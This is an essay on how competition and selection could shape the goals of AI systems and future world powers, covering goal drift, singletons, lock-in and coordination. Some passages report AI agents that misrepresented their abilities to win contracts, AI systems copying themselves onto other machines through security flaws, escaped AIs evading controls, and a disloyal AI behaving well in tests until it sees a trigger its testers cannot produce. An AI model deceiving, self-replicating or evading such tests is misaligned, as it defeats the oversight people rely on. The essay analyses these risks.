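The founding prompt told agents that they worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a numeric answer. Every agent submitted one in every round, so the later generations still followed the instruction literally. But in the market that charged for tokens, late prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", and nine answers in ten were wrong. In eight of the ten runs in that market, all the final agents descended from a single founder, so a lineage could take over completely and still lose the purpose of its original instructions.

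This also limits what Harris's remedy can achieve. Counting tokens is objective and leaves no human evaluator to deceive, yet it produced agents that were nearly useless. The experiment is a modest test of goal stability because it used one model and one kind of task. The instructions evolved, but any dispositions Claude had from training stayed the same.

Other experiments separate a line's loyalty to its disposition from its success. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) describes populations of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, in which successful players replace less successful ones. In one example, a population that began with eight aggressive players, two cooperative ones and some neutral ones was entirely aggressive after 29 replacements. No line changed its attitude, but only one attitude survived. (The aggressive players' head start makes this weak evidence that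 aggression generally wins.)

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which 512 users copy the AI assistants and attitudes of users who do better, over 2,000 generations. Each time, there is a 0.25% chance that a random alternative replaces either one. A line of copies therefore has less than a 1% chance of passing on its starting attitude through every generation without mutation. The population still settles around a fairly stable mix, so an attitude can remain common even though hardly any line has kept it without interruption.

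The underlying language model matters too. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which the better-performing half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. These agents changed themselves instead of dying out, but the result is what we would expect from Harris's model when deception helps agents compete.

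### Borrowing a rival's advantage

In Harris's tree, one line cannot borrow from another. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI companies constantly copy one another's innovations. If the copier could adopt the new design's engineering and still love books, its fitness would rise from 2 to 3 and its share would stop falling. This is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applied to design. Copying works only if the copier can adopt what makes the new design successful without its indifference to books. That may be difficult, because the prompts that saved tokens for the arithmetic agents also introduced errors.

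A line of AI systems can keep its starting goal under selection if it copies the goal accurately and the goal doesn't slow its growth, or if it can borrow enough from rivals to make up for slower growth. People could also help by giving more computing power to lines that keep the goal, as long as they can recognise those lines and still decide which programs run.

People may not always decide which AI systems get copied. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines. Boudry agrees that AIs reproducing without supervision could evolve to be selfish, and thinks some will probably escape eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the escaped ones. But imperfect controls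 favour the AIs that evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors want AI reproduction to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", but no company or government has that kind of power over everyone else's computers.

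## A single world power and its outside rivals

A government with authority over every computer on Earth could decide which AI systems got copied, and no rival could run the ones it had banned. Bostrom argued in 2004 that if unchecked competition is leading to a terrible outcome, only a power of this kind could prevent it. He saw no strong reason to assume that competition is or isn't leading there.

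### Why a local power isn't enough

Bostrom considers two remedies for a population in which ruthless agents outgrow eudaimonic ones. Society can stop ruthless agents from arising, or it can change the rewards so that eudaimonic agents do well too.

Bostrom calls prevention a non-starter. Even exactly copied uploads would keep changing, and some would be eager to multiply from the start. Prevention would require removing the eager ones from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to do this. He would use prevention only as a supplement, for example by outlawing powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

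The remaining option is to change the rewards, which laws and customs already shape in every society. Bostrom would tax efficient but joyless ways of working and subsidise eudaimonic agents, because an outright ban would waste too much. Many ruthless agents could stay, since robots that owned property and felt nothing might enlarge the economy so much that eudaimonic agents had more in total, even with a smaller share.

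Private spending probably wouldn't be enough. A million people may all want music-lovers to exist in a thousand years, but each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else and the music-lovers die out.

A tax can solve this problem only where the government has power. Imagine two equally rich states. In the northern one, musicians own half the wealth and workaholics own the rest. Without a tax, the musicians' wealth grows by 2% a year and the workaholics' by 3%, so after 500 years the musicians hold less than 1% of the wealth. If the state taxes the workaholics and gives the money to the musicians, both groups' wealth can grow by 2.5% a year, and the musicians keep their half.

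The southern state has only workaholics and grows by 3% a year. After 500 years, the north's share of the two states' combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 8%, and the musicians hold 4% of the combined total. The tax has worked perfectly inside the north, but selection now acts between states instead of between people. Bostrom expects eudaimonic powers in this position to become marginal, die out or repeal their policies.

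The tax slowed the musicians' decline but didn't stop it. Without the tax, they would have held only about 0.25% of the combined wealth. One government over both states could keep the musicians at their original quarter of that wealth permanently by taking about 0.25% of the workaholics' wealth each year, because there would be no third state to outgrow it.

This argument assumes that a state grows more slowly if it spends resources on protecting its values. A state that put off its concerts until the contest was over, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do, could grow as fast as the south, but this only helps if the contest ends. Tokugawa Japan was a local power that relaxed too early. The shoguns stopped their own lords from competing, but foreign navies kept improving in the years before Perry arrived.

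### Why size isn't enough

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a dominant institution could keep its position for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs, and tries to stay in power.

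Finnveden and his co-authors think a difference in values can decide a contest only if the two sides are nearly equal. New technology often favours some values over others, as farming favoured hierarchy. A side with 49% of the world's resources needs to use them only about 4% more effectively to match a side with 51%, but a faction with 1% would have to be 99 times as effective as everyone else. They find it implausible that any technology would give one set of values such an advantage.

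That argument is convincing for a sudden challenge, but a rival can also catch up slowly. An independent rival that holds 1% of the world's resources and grows by 3% a year would eventually catch up with a power that holds the other 99% and grows by 2%, if those rates continued.

| Years from the start | Rival's share of the world's resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 6.6% |
| 300 | 16% |
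| 400 | 33% |
| 471 | 50% |

By the time the rival catches up, the larger power is about 11,000 times as rich as when it started, so it would have seen only steady growth in its own accounts. This could happen much faster in an automated economy. If the rival doubled its resources every four weeks and the larger power every eight, the rival would catch up in about a year.

The larger power could prevent this by taking just under 1% of the rival's wealth every year, which would hold the rival's growth to 2%, but collecting the money would be difficult. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5% of the world's output might have considerable leverage over one with 95%. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A rival with such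 weapons could refuse to pay, and a power that couldn't make it pay would not have world control, however rich it was. A country of ordinary size might be able to conquer the world if it alone could block nuclear missiles.

Size can also help a leader grow. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI would let countries turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

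output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − kYt)

Here Y is the country's starting output and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If a bloc starts with 60% of world output and at first grows by 3% a year, the rest of the world at first grows by 2%. The bloc has 86% of world output after 30 years and 98% after 33. The formula soon gives infinite output, so physical limits must eventually take over. The bloc has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc of their own.

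Davidson doubts that a leading country could outgrow the rest, mainly because followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer technology that the leader had to invent. He tentatively concludes that the leader could do it only by making a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that turns into lasting dominance.

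Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, it would still have them after other countries caught up technologically.

### What a dominant power has to block

If loyal AI systems do all the work a dominant institution depends on, nobody can bring it down by going on strike. Opponents would have to attack it or outgrow it. Finnveden and his co-authors think the institution could stay in power by preventing others from having weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution of similar strength, or settling space without authorisation. The rival that grows by 3% a year is an example of the second threat, and the institution would have centuries to notice it.

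At the extreme, the institution could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year, which is far more than the average person produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would be under $900 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so the institution could probably afford this eventually. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt it would need to go that far. They are describing what is feasible, and they count locking in bad values among the dangers.

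Computer security is the least certain of a single world power's defences, because one successful hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. Its AI guards might also fail to understand what a more capable AI was planning, so it might have to keep the best AI for itself or ban any AI better than its guards. A ban would protect it from people on Earth, but would leave it technologically backward if it ever met a power it hadn't been able to restrain.

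Escape into space threatens a single world power because, as Hanson pointed out, settlers with a head start and equally fast ships can't be caught. This threat would end once the world power's own settlers held everything within reach, but those settlers could become rivals too. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the world power's laws, including a law that any descendants must share this desire. Checks on new colonists would become stricter as technology improved.

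The stricter checks matter a great deal over many generations. If each generation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing rebels, the chance of a rebellion within 1,000 generations is 63%. If stricter checks halve that chance every generation, the total risk never exceeds 1 in 500, however many generations follow. Bostrom adds that a singleton could wait to settle space widely until its methods were good enough. The delay would not put it at a disadvantage if nobody else is racing.

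### Alien civilisations

Finnveden and his co-authors name aliens as the main exception to their argument, because an alien civilisation could already be the stronger side at first contact. If nobody can seize territory that someone else holds, each side could keep its territory and goals, but the outcome is hard to predict if invasion works. Asked about this after his 2025 talk, Carlsmith said that a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to fully grown power-maximisers or get caught in wasteful arms races with them. Assadi credits Finnveden with the more general point that the problem of competition returns every time two civilisations meet.

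The best-known argument that aliens are on their way starts from how early humans appeared in the history of the universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models the emergence of a civilisation as a series of very unlikely steps. If there are n such steps, the chance that a planet completes them all in time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so nearly all civilisations should appear long after ours.

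Hanson and his co-authors explain why we arrived so early by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, which would leave nowhere empty for latecomers to evolve. By their estimate, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they expand at close to the speed of light, so they would arrive soon after the first light from their territory.

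If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, we aren't especially early and the argument is much weaker. The answer also depends on what we should infer from our own existence. Tristan Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, ran the calculation under several assumptions. If our existence favours theories on which there are many civilisations like ours, we should be almost certain that many expanding civilisations will appear in the part of the universe we could ever affect. If we should instead reason as though our civilisation were picked at random from all those that exist, Cook is about 85% confident that none will appear there, unless planets around long-lived stars are habitable.

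Astronomers have found no sign of such civilisations. A survey called G-HAT looked for galaxies that glow with waste heat because a civilisation is using most of their starlight, and found no obvious cases. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) takes this as evidence that conspicuous galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent, but suggests that others might expand less visibly. The survey is only weak evidence against the very fast expanders that Hanson and his co-authors describe, because we would not expect to have seen them yet even if they exist.

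Carlsmith prefers the simpler explanation that life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely big. He guesses that nobody else is within reach, and he distrusts the elaborate reasoning behind the rival view. Being elaborate doesn't make that reasoning wrong, but its calculations give opposite answers depending on an assumption that nobody can check with a telescope.

The two sides disagree much less about timing. In a scenario that Cook considers especially likely if aliens are common, we would first see them in about 1.5 billion years. The chance that their light reaches us within the next century is one in twenty million. A world power could therefore expect to have no alien rivals for a very long time.

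It could also spend some of that time thinking, and lose little by doing so. Suppose the nearest alien powers start 500 million light-years away in every direction, and everyone expands at nearly the speed of light. If the world power waits a million years before setting out, each border ends up half a million light-years closer to its starting point, and it loses about 0.6% of the territory it would otherwise have held. By contrast, in the race between neighbours 10 light-years apart, a ten-year delay was enough to lose everything.

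A permanent ban on better technology would be much more dangerous than a long pause, because the world power would still be behind when aliens arrived. If it survives long enough, though, the danger from outside ends. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach, so a power that controlled its own group of galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again.

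### The contest before control

World control can protect only the goals its holder has when it wins. Assadi points out that competition may change what people value before anyone can stop it, so whoever later chooses the future will do so according to the changed values. If, during a long struggle, the book-lover's successors came to enjoy saving more than reading, they would use their control to protect saving.

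The length of the contest also affects who wins. Suppose ruthless powers start with 10% of the world's resources and grow 10% faster per round than eudaimonic ones. They hold 15% after 5 rounds, 43% after 20 and 93% after 50. If a power's chance of taking control is proportional to its resources, a eudaimonic power will probably win a short contest but almost certainly won't win a long one. Ending the contest early limits selection for ruthlessness, but gives the winner less time to work out what it wants.

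Even a peaceful route to world control may favour ruthless actors. Davidson notes that a country could outgrow the rest without attacking anyone, but it would have to keep useful technology from other countries, including democracies, which would make the whole world poorer. He thinks many Americans would find this unappealing, but a small group that had seized power in a coup might be willing to do it.

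Bostrom is more hopeful about eudaimonic agents' chances in a war, because he doesn't expect them all to be on one side. Each coalition would want allies and might offer them good terms. Advanced agents might also be able to prove, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, that they were permanently committed to an alliance. Eudaimonic agents that joined the winning side would then be safe from their partners after the victory, even if they had been poor fighters.

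A permanent winning alliance would be a singleton, so Bostrom would prefer to create a singleton by agreement rather than through war. Governments made their most ambitious attempts at world organisation so far, the League of Nations and the United Nations, only after world wars, and neither body could overrule the great powers.

### Whose goals control protects

An agent with world control no longer has to match outside competitors, so it can restore things it cut to keep up with them, such as reading rooms, without losing ground. It has this freedom only while it can stop its rivals, and it may not gain that ability until long after it becomes the largest power. Assadi observes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth. Complex life here probably has about a billion years left, so a million years would be roughly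 a thousandth of that.

Once one agent controls the world, all the others depend on it. The book-lover would keep its books only if the winner allowed it. The winner might be generous, or might let the population change its policies by voting, which Finnveden and his co-authors consider compatible with preventing revolutions. But there would be no outsiders to help the losers or to check a bad singleton. Bostrom notes that when only a single country adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and more successful societies can serve as a model for reform.

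Joining the winning coalition may not be enough either. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. Members of the coalition would then have as much to fear from one another as they once had from outsiders. A shared ideology or a binding commitment might prevent this, and if the bloc is a single country, its government could.

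## Rivalry and drift inside a single world power

A government strong enough to stop its provinces from fighting one another would still contain competitors. Ministries compete for budgets, officials for promotion, and AI systems for the computing power to run more copies of themselves. World control removes external rivals but not internal ones, which it may make harder to restrain.

### Competition for budgets and copies

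Suppose a world power has two provinces that start with equal budgets. Honest offices hold 80% of the eastern budget and 20% of the western one. The other offices put their effort into winning money instead of doing their jobs. Ten years later, a self-serving office gets 10% more money than an honest office that started at the same size in the same province. But honest work makes a province richer, so the eastern economy grows by 80% over the decade and the western one by only 20%.

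| Honest offices' share of the budget | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| In the east | 80% | 78.4% |
| In the west | 20% | 18.5% |
| In both together, if each province keeps what it earns | 50% | 54.5% |
| In both together, if the capital gives them equal budgets | 50% | 48.5% |

Honest offices lose share within both provinces. Their overall share can grow only if the better-run province, the east, outgrows the other, and a capital that equalizes budgets, perhaps for good reasons, prevents that. Even without equal budgets, the gain is temporary, because once the east holds nearly everything, it has no worse-run province left to outgrow, and its honest offices keep losing share.

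Biologists call this multilevel selection, because individuals compete within groups while the groups compete with one another. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, lists three ways to curb selfishness within groups: policing from above, enforcement by equals, and harsher competition between groups. A world power has no outside rival, so it loses the third method at the top level. It can still make its provinces or firms compete, and according to *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on the same blog, governments often do this. But someone inside the government must then choose what they compete for and judge who has won.

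### Taxes, subsidies and bans

Bostrom argues that a single world power, or "singleton", is stable only if it regulates its "internal ecology" of agents so that none of them can overturn its constitution. The taxes, subsidies and bans he proposes for protecting eudaimonic agents could serve this purpose too, and the singleton could also limit what other agents may own.

A tax can equalise growth, but it can't stop agents from changing their minds. Bostrom points out that some eudaimonic agents will lose their eudaimonic preferences or have offspring without them, and that at least as many agents must move the other way to make up for it. Say 1% of music-lovers lose their taste for music each generation and 0.1% of everyone else acquires it. Even if taxes keep both groups growing equally fast, the music-lovers' share heads towards

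0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) = 9%

whatever it was at the start. To hold on to half the population, they would need the two rates to be equal.

Regulators also have to act in time. Bostrom thinks a singleton could allow novelty and experiment, because it could still step in later if something turned malignant. How long it can wait depends on how fast the new thing grows. Suppose a new type of agent starts with a millionth of the world's resources, and the ratio of its resources to everyone else's doubles each year. After ten years it has only 0.1% of the total, which is easy to overlook. Ten years after that, it has half. If the ratio doubles every day instead, the agent reaches half in about 20 days, so regulators who meet monthly could miss the whole takeover.

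The regulators are competitors too. A reader of Overcoming Bias asks what would stop a world government, which by definition has no competition, from corrupting its own mechanisms. If workaholics captured its tax office, a world power would have no neighbours to learn from, so it would have to notice the problem itself, which requires some agents whose goals have not changed.

### Keeping a recorded goal

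Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that a single world power could have agents whose goals stay stable. It notes that people's goals change when they are starving, grow old, come under pressure from others, or hear a new argument. Leaders also die, and their heirs may disagree with them. AI systems need not age or go hungry, and people who understood how training shapes an AI's goals might be able to remove several of the other causes.

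An institution could also record its goals much more fully than any past institution did. It could store a whole mind that understood its purpose, keep copies all over the world, and start one up whenever a hard question arose. By contrast, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined.

Exact copying protects the stored mind, but the AI systems that run the world have to learn. If their values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, learning may change those values. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore want to give less power to systems that have learned a lot. Workers would return to a tested state as often as their jobs allowed, like the members of Shulman's superorganisms. If an AI engineer needed long experience, copies of it that had spent much less time on the problem would have to approve each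 design. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief them differently and let them argue before voting.

Voting works very well against random drift. If each of 11 copies independently has a 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority is wrong only about once in 3,400 decisions. But adding voters makes a shared weakness worse. If a bad argument has a 60% chance of persuading any copy that hears it, it persuades a majority of 11 copies 75% of the time and a majority of 101 copies about 98% of the time.

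To catch shared errors, the institution could describe the new conclusion to copies that haven't heard the argument and see whether they object. But they may also object to a good argument. An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider anything that produced such disagreements, halt all progress in philosophy, and, at the extreme, stop technological and social change. Finnveden and his co-authors hope few institutions would go so far. They also warn that repeatedly resetting minds would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and perhaps if they were AIs.

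Tests could also miss a disloyal AI. It could behave perfectly until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. The institution could closely supervise the AI whenever such a thing appeared, or try to read its intentions from its internal workings, though nobody knows how readable those would be.

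Finnveden and his co-authors consider their arguments about storing goals and holding off rivals solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but say they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the idea deserves a probability of at least 20%.

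### Drift at a distance

All these checks require comparing one mind with another, which can take a very long time in space. A power that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring solar systems and exchange messages within years. But if it filled the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across, a region 50,000 light-years from the capital could change its goals and the capital would not find out for 50,000 years. A fleet travelling at 90% of the speed of light would then need another 56,000 years to get there.

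Neighbours could respond much sooner. A loyal system 10 light-years away could have ships there about 21 years after the change. A very large power would therefore have to rely on each region to watch the next, which works unless neighbours drift together. They might well do so if a persuasive idea changed them, since ideas travel at the speed of light, faster than any fleet.

The more systems a world power runs, the more often one of them will fail, even if each is very reliable. If it runs a billion systems and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of abandoning its goals in any year, about one will do so every year on average.

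Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a power can spread over great distances and keep its goals stable if every expedition sets out with stable goals. Two branches that met after millions of years might have developed different ways of doing things, but they could settle the differences by a procedure that both had stored before they parted. This seems right for branches that have kept their goals, but a branch that had lost them would have no reason to follow the procedure. It would be an outside rival that already knew the power's defences.

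Once the expansion of space had permanently separated distant galaxies, their settlers could no longer threaten one another, but they would also be unable to correct drift in one another's goals.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson doubts that a world government's values would stay the same even on one planet. He has developed this argument since 2024 under the name "cultural drift". By culture he means the habits and values that people copy from one another. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk in which he compares cultures to species. He says that competition between species matters more than evolution within a species, and that the same is true of cultures. Cultures used to stay suited to their surroundings because poorly suited ones died out.

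Hanson thinks selection among cultures has almost stopped, and he gives several reasons in a passage that Overcoming Bias reproduces. For more than a century, the world economy has taken less than twenty years to double, so the conditions a culture has to suit keep changing. People admire activists who push for large cultural changes that have little to do with survival. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite world culture, which leaves little variety to select from. Because of wealth, health and peace, cultures hardly ever die. The main remaining pressure is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

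Falling birth rates are Hanson's chief example of the result. If women everywhere had 1.4 children on average, when about 2.1 are needed to keep the population steady, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the last. Eight billion people would become fewer than a million in 23 generations, or roughly 700 years. Hanson doesn't expect the population to fall that far, because insular groups with many children would take over first. The Amish number about 400,000 and have recently been doubling about every 20 years. At that rate there would be 8 billion of them in under 300 years. Humanity would survive but might lose much of what Hanson values in today's civilisation.

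In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, published on Overcoming Bias in May 2026, Hanson uses this to argue against world government. He uses "good" to mean following shared norms that hold back dangerous competition, and "evil" to mean competing hard in ways those norms condemn. He argues that people have stayed adapted to their world mostly through "evil". Foragers became clever mainly by plotting against one another while pretending to serve the group. War shaped farming societies, and capitalism has shaped industrial ones.

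Hanson disputes the usual argument for world government, that we must coordinate to stop competition from destroying our precious, stable, shared values. He says these values have been changing fast and for the worse, so they are neither stable nor especially precious. In his view, people who want to keep something unusual, such as open inquiry, would have to make it part of a culture that can survive competition. He thinks this now means letting capitalism run nearly everything, with for-profit governments and investors who pay parents to raise profitable children.

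Hanson used to worry that a world government would rot, lead civilisation to destroy itself or forbid people to settle space. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* adds the worry that it might work too well. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He thinks a world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might be very good at blocking rivals while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. Presumably it could also block the insular groups.

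By July 2026 Hanson had come to favour steering culture deliberately. On Overcoming Bias he lists three requirements: learning how to manage cultures, building more competent governments, and getting people to value adaptation, which he considers the hardest. A government might aim to bring forward the date when a million people live in space, since a collapsing civilisation would miss it. This weakens the case against world control, because if steering can replace selection, a world power could in principle steer itself. The danger would then be giving it the wrong goal.

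### Whether recorded goals would drift

Hanson claims that values change without outside competition and that they become worse at helping their holders survive and multiply. These two claims have different consequences for an agent that wants to keep its goals.

Hanson's evidence for the first claim comes from human cultures, in which children pick up values by imitation and nobody can consult the founders. An institution like the one Finnveden and his co-authors describe could consult its founders every day. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked Hanson why superintelligent AIs would be any less prone to drift than people. He replied that he separates the risks posed by all our descendants from the risks specific to AI, and that few risks are specific to AI. He seems to expect AIs to drift much as other descendants would, but he didn't explain in that reply why accurate records and resets wouldn't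 help.

A better reason for doubt is that an agent has to know what its goal is before it can record it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Someone who loves a song might not mind losing it as long as hip hop survives, or losing hip hop as long as people still enjoy music, or even losing music if something equally complex and expressive replaces it. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. The book-lover has the same difficulty. If it records a love of printed paper, its successors may guard warehouses that nobody visits. It could instead record a love of whatever makes reading worthwhile, but its successors could keep reinterpreting that phrase for a million years while leaving the wording unchanged.

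Grace suggested that people have a few core values, such as experiencing happiness, that underlie the ones that change. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. In another conversation, which Lantz paraphrases, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that most ancient people would approve of our values if they had time to reflect on them. We can't ask them, but a civilisation that stored minds could ask its own ancestors. It would still have to decide whether to treat their disapproval as a warning.

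The second claim matters less to an agent with world control. A reader replying to Hanson points out that "maladaptive" doesn't mean "bad", because what is good depends on what people want, not on what their genes would favour. If the book-lover ruled the world, it could spend a tenth of its time reading without losing anything to a rival.

A world power would still have to remain capable of ruling. If its power stations failed or its guards stopped checking anything, the books would eventually be lost too. Hanson's old worry about rot therefore applies even to an agent that has no interest in evolutionary success. Rivals force a state to prove its competence, but a world power has no rivals and must test itself. It could do so by staging emergencies, as long as the offices being tested didn't design them.

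Hanson's own remedy offers little goal stability. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked him how a culture that adapts to everything else could keep one value fixed. The reader said that whenever open inquiry became a burden, people would be tempted to define it more narrowly or put off the audits that would show they had abandoned it. Hanson replied that he imagined no inviolable rules, only well-liked features mixed in with the rest. The reader feared that the real choice was between total adaptation and total stasis. Hanson thought total stasis infeasible. The reader agreed that it couldn't last forever, but argued that worldwide stasis would last longer than any mixture. For an agent that cares only about keeping its goal, the reader seems to be right. Finnveden and his co-authors are likewise most confident of stability in a world that stagnates.

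### The costs of strict control

Joe Carlsmith takes the threat from locust values seriously, but in his 2025 talk he also discussed the possible dangers of suppressing them. The controllers could become tyrants, or they could merely be incompetent and preside over a uniform society that had stopped exploring and learning. Like guilds and monopolies, they would be tempted to crush newcomers just for being new. Carlsmith compares them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children after a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Competition also happens at so many levels, from ideas to whole societies, that he isn't sure what shutting it down would mean.

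He stresses that people who call for more control tend to picture their favourite version of it and may get a different one. If a future of unrestrained competition is worth 20, well-run control 100 and a dead tyranny 0, control is the better bet when it has more than a 20% chance of turning out well. If the tyranny is full of suffering and worth −50, the chance has to be above about 47%.

The methods that protect a good goal would protect a tyrant's goal equally well. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argued that totalitarian regimes last only if they can find loyal successors. As long as freer countries exist, a regime has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and some of those leaders stop believing in the regime. He concluded that the great dangers were technology that solves succession and movement towards world government. A world power run by AI systems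 that never age would involve both. It is uncertain how much ageing matters by itself. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if he did not age. But those dictators had foreign rivals and staff who could desert them.

Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from agents with locust values. Finnveden et al. suggest a form of restraint that gives up less, in which an institution resists all change except through a few processes it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Citizens could then correct a mistake in the original goal, but they could also vote to abandon the goal, and they might be persuaded to do so by whoever had become best at winning votes.

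## Agreements, merged goals and strong defences in place of world control

World control could protect a tyrant's goal as well as a good one, so agents have reason to look for protection that doesn't put anyone in control of the world. Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competition from determining the future. A world government could ban practices that help people win but that almost nobody wants. Independent powers could coordinate well enough to ban them by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a power could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

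Assadi uses these conditions to put a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if no world government) × P(no strong defence, if neither of the others)

To take some invented figures, suppose someone sees a 50% chance that no world government will form, a 60% chance that strong coordination will then fail too, and a 50% chance that defence won't be strong enough either. Since 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, this person should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 15% or more. It could be more because a world government might form too late, or form and let competition run anyway. (Assadi would lower the figure to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first.)

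The bound assumes that competition always decides the outcome when all three conditions are absent. If it does so only 80% of the time, the bound falls to 12%. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is one reason to doubt that it always does, though rivals who kept their shares might still waste so much competing that nobody would have chosen the result.

The three probabilities also affect one another. Weapons that make conquest easy undermine defence, but also make it more likely that somebody conquers the world and forms a government. Mistrust could prevent both a voluntary world government and a strong treaty. Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold, a modest claim that seems right.

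### Why rational rivals might fight

People sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was probably fairly easy because a boat that took a good spot out of turn would meet the boat whose turn it was. Such an agreement would be harder to enforce between great powers, which have more to hide and more to gain by cheating.

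Suppose A and B both want all of a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B, so both would do better to split the territory 60/40. Any split that gives A between 48% and 68% beats war for both of them, because they can share the 20% that war would have destroyed. If they can't divide the prize, as with a disputed throne, they can hold a lottery that A has a 60% chance of winning.

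Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why rational rivals might fight anyway. They may have private information and so disagree about who would win. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 and fighting would destroy a fifth of it. If B thinks its own chance of winning is 70%, it expects 0.56 from fighting and won't accept less. If A thinks its own chance is 60%, it won't accept less than 0.48, and the two demands add up to more than the whole territory. A smaller disagreement wouldn't rule out a deal, because some split satisfies both as long as the chances they give themselves add up to no more than 125%.

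A can't correct B's mistake just by claiming to be strong, because a weak A would make the same claim. Proving its strength might also weaken A. For example, the United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy find them. Zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader was, and AI decision-makers might be able to let others inspect their reasoning. But Assadi warns that technology might help deception more.

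Rivals who agree about the odds of winning may still fight if a deal would change those odds. Suppose A gets its 60%, and the extra resources raise its chance of winning a later war to 80%. Fighting would then be worth only 0.16 to B, so A could demand up to 84% of the territory. If B expects this to leave it with less than 0.32, it does better to fight at once.

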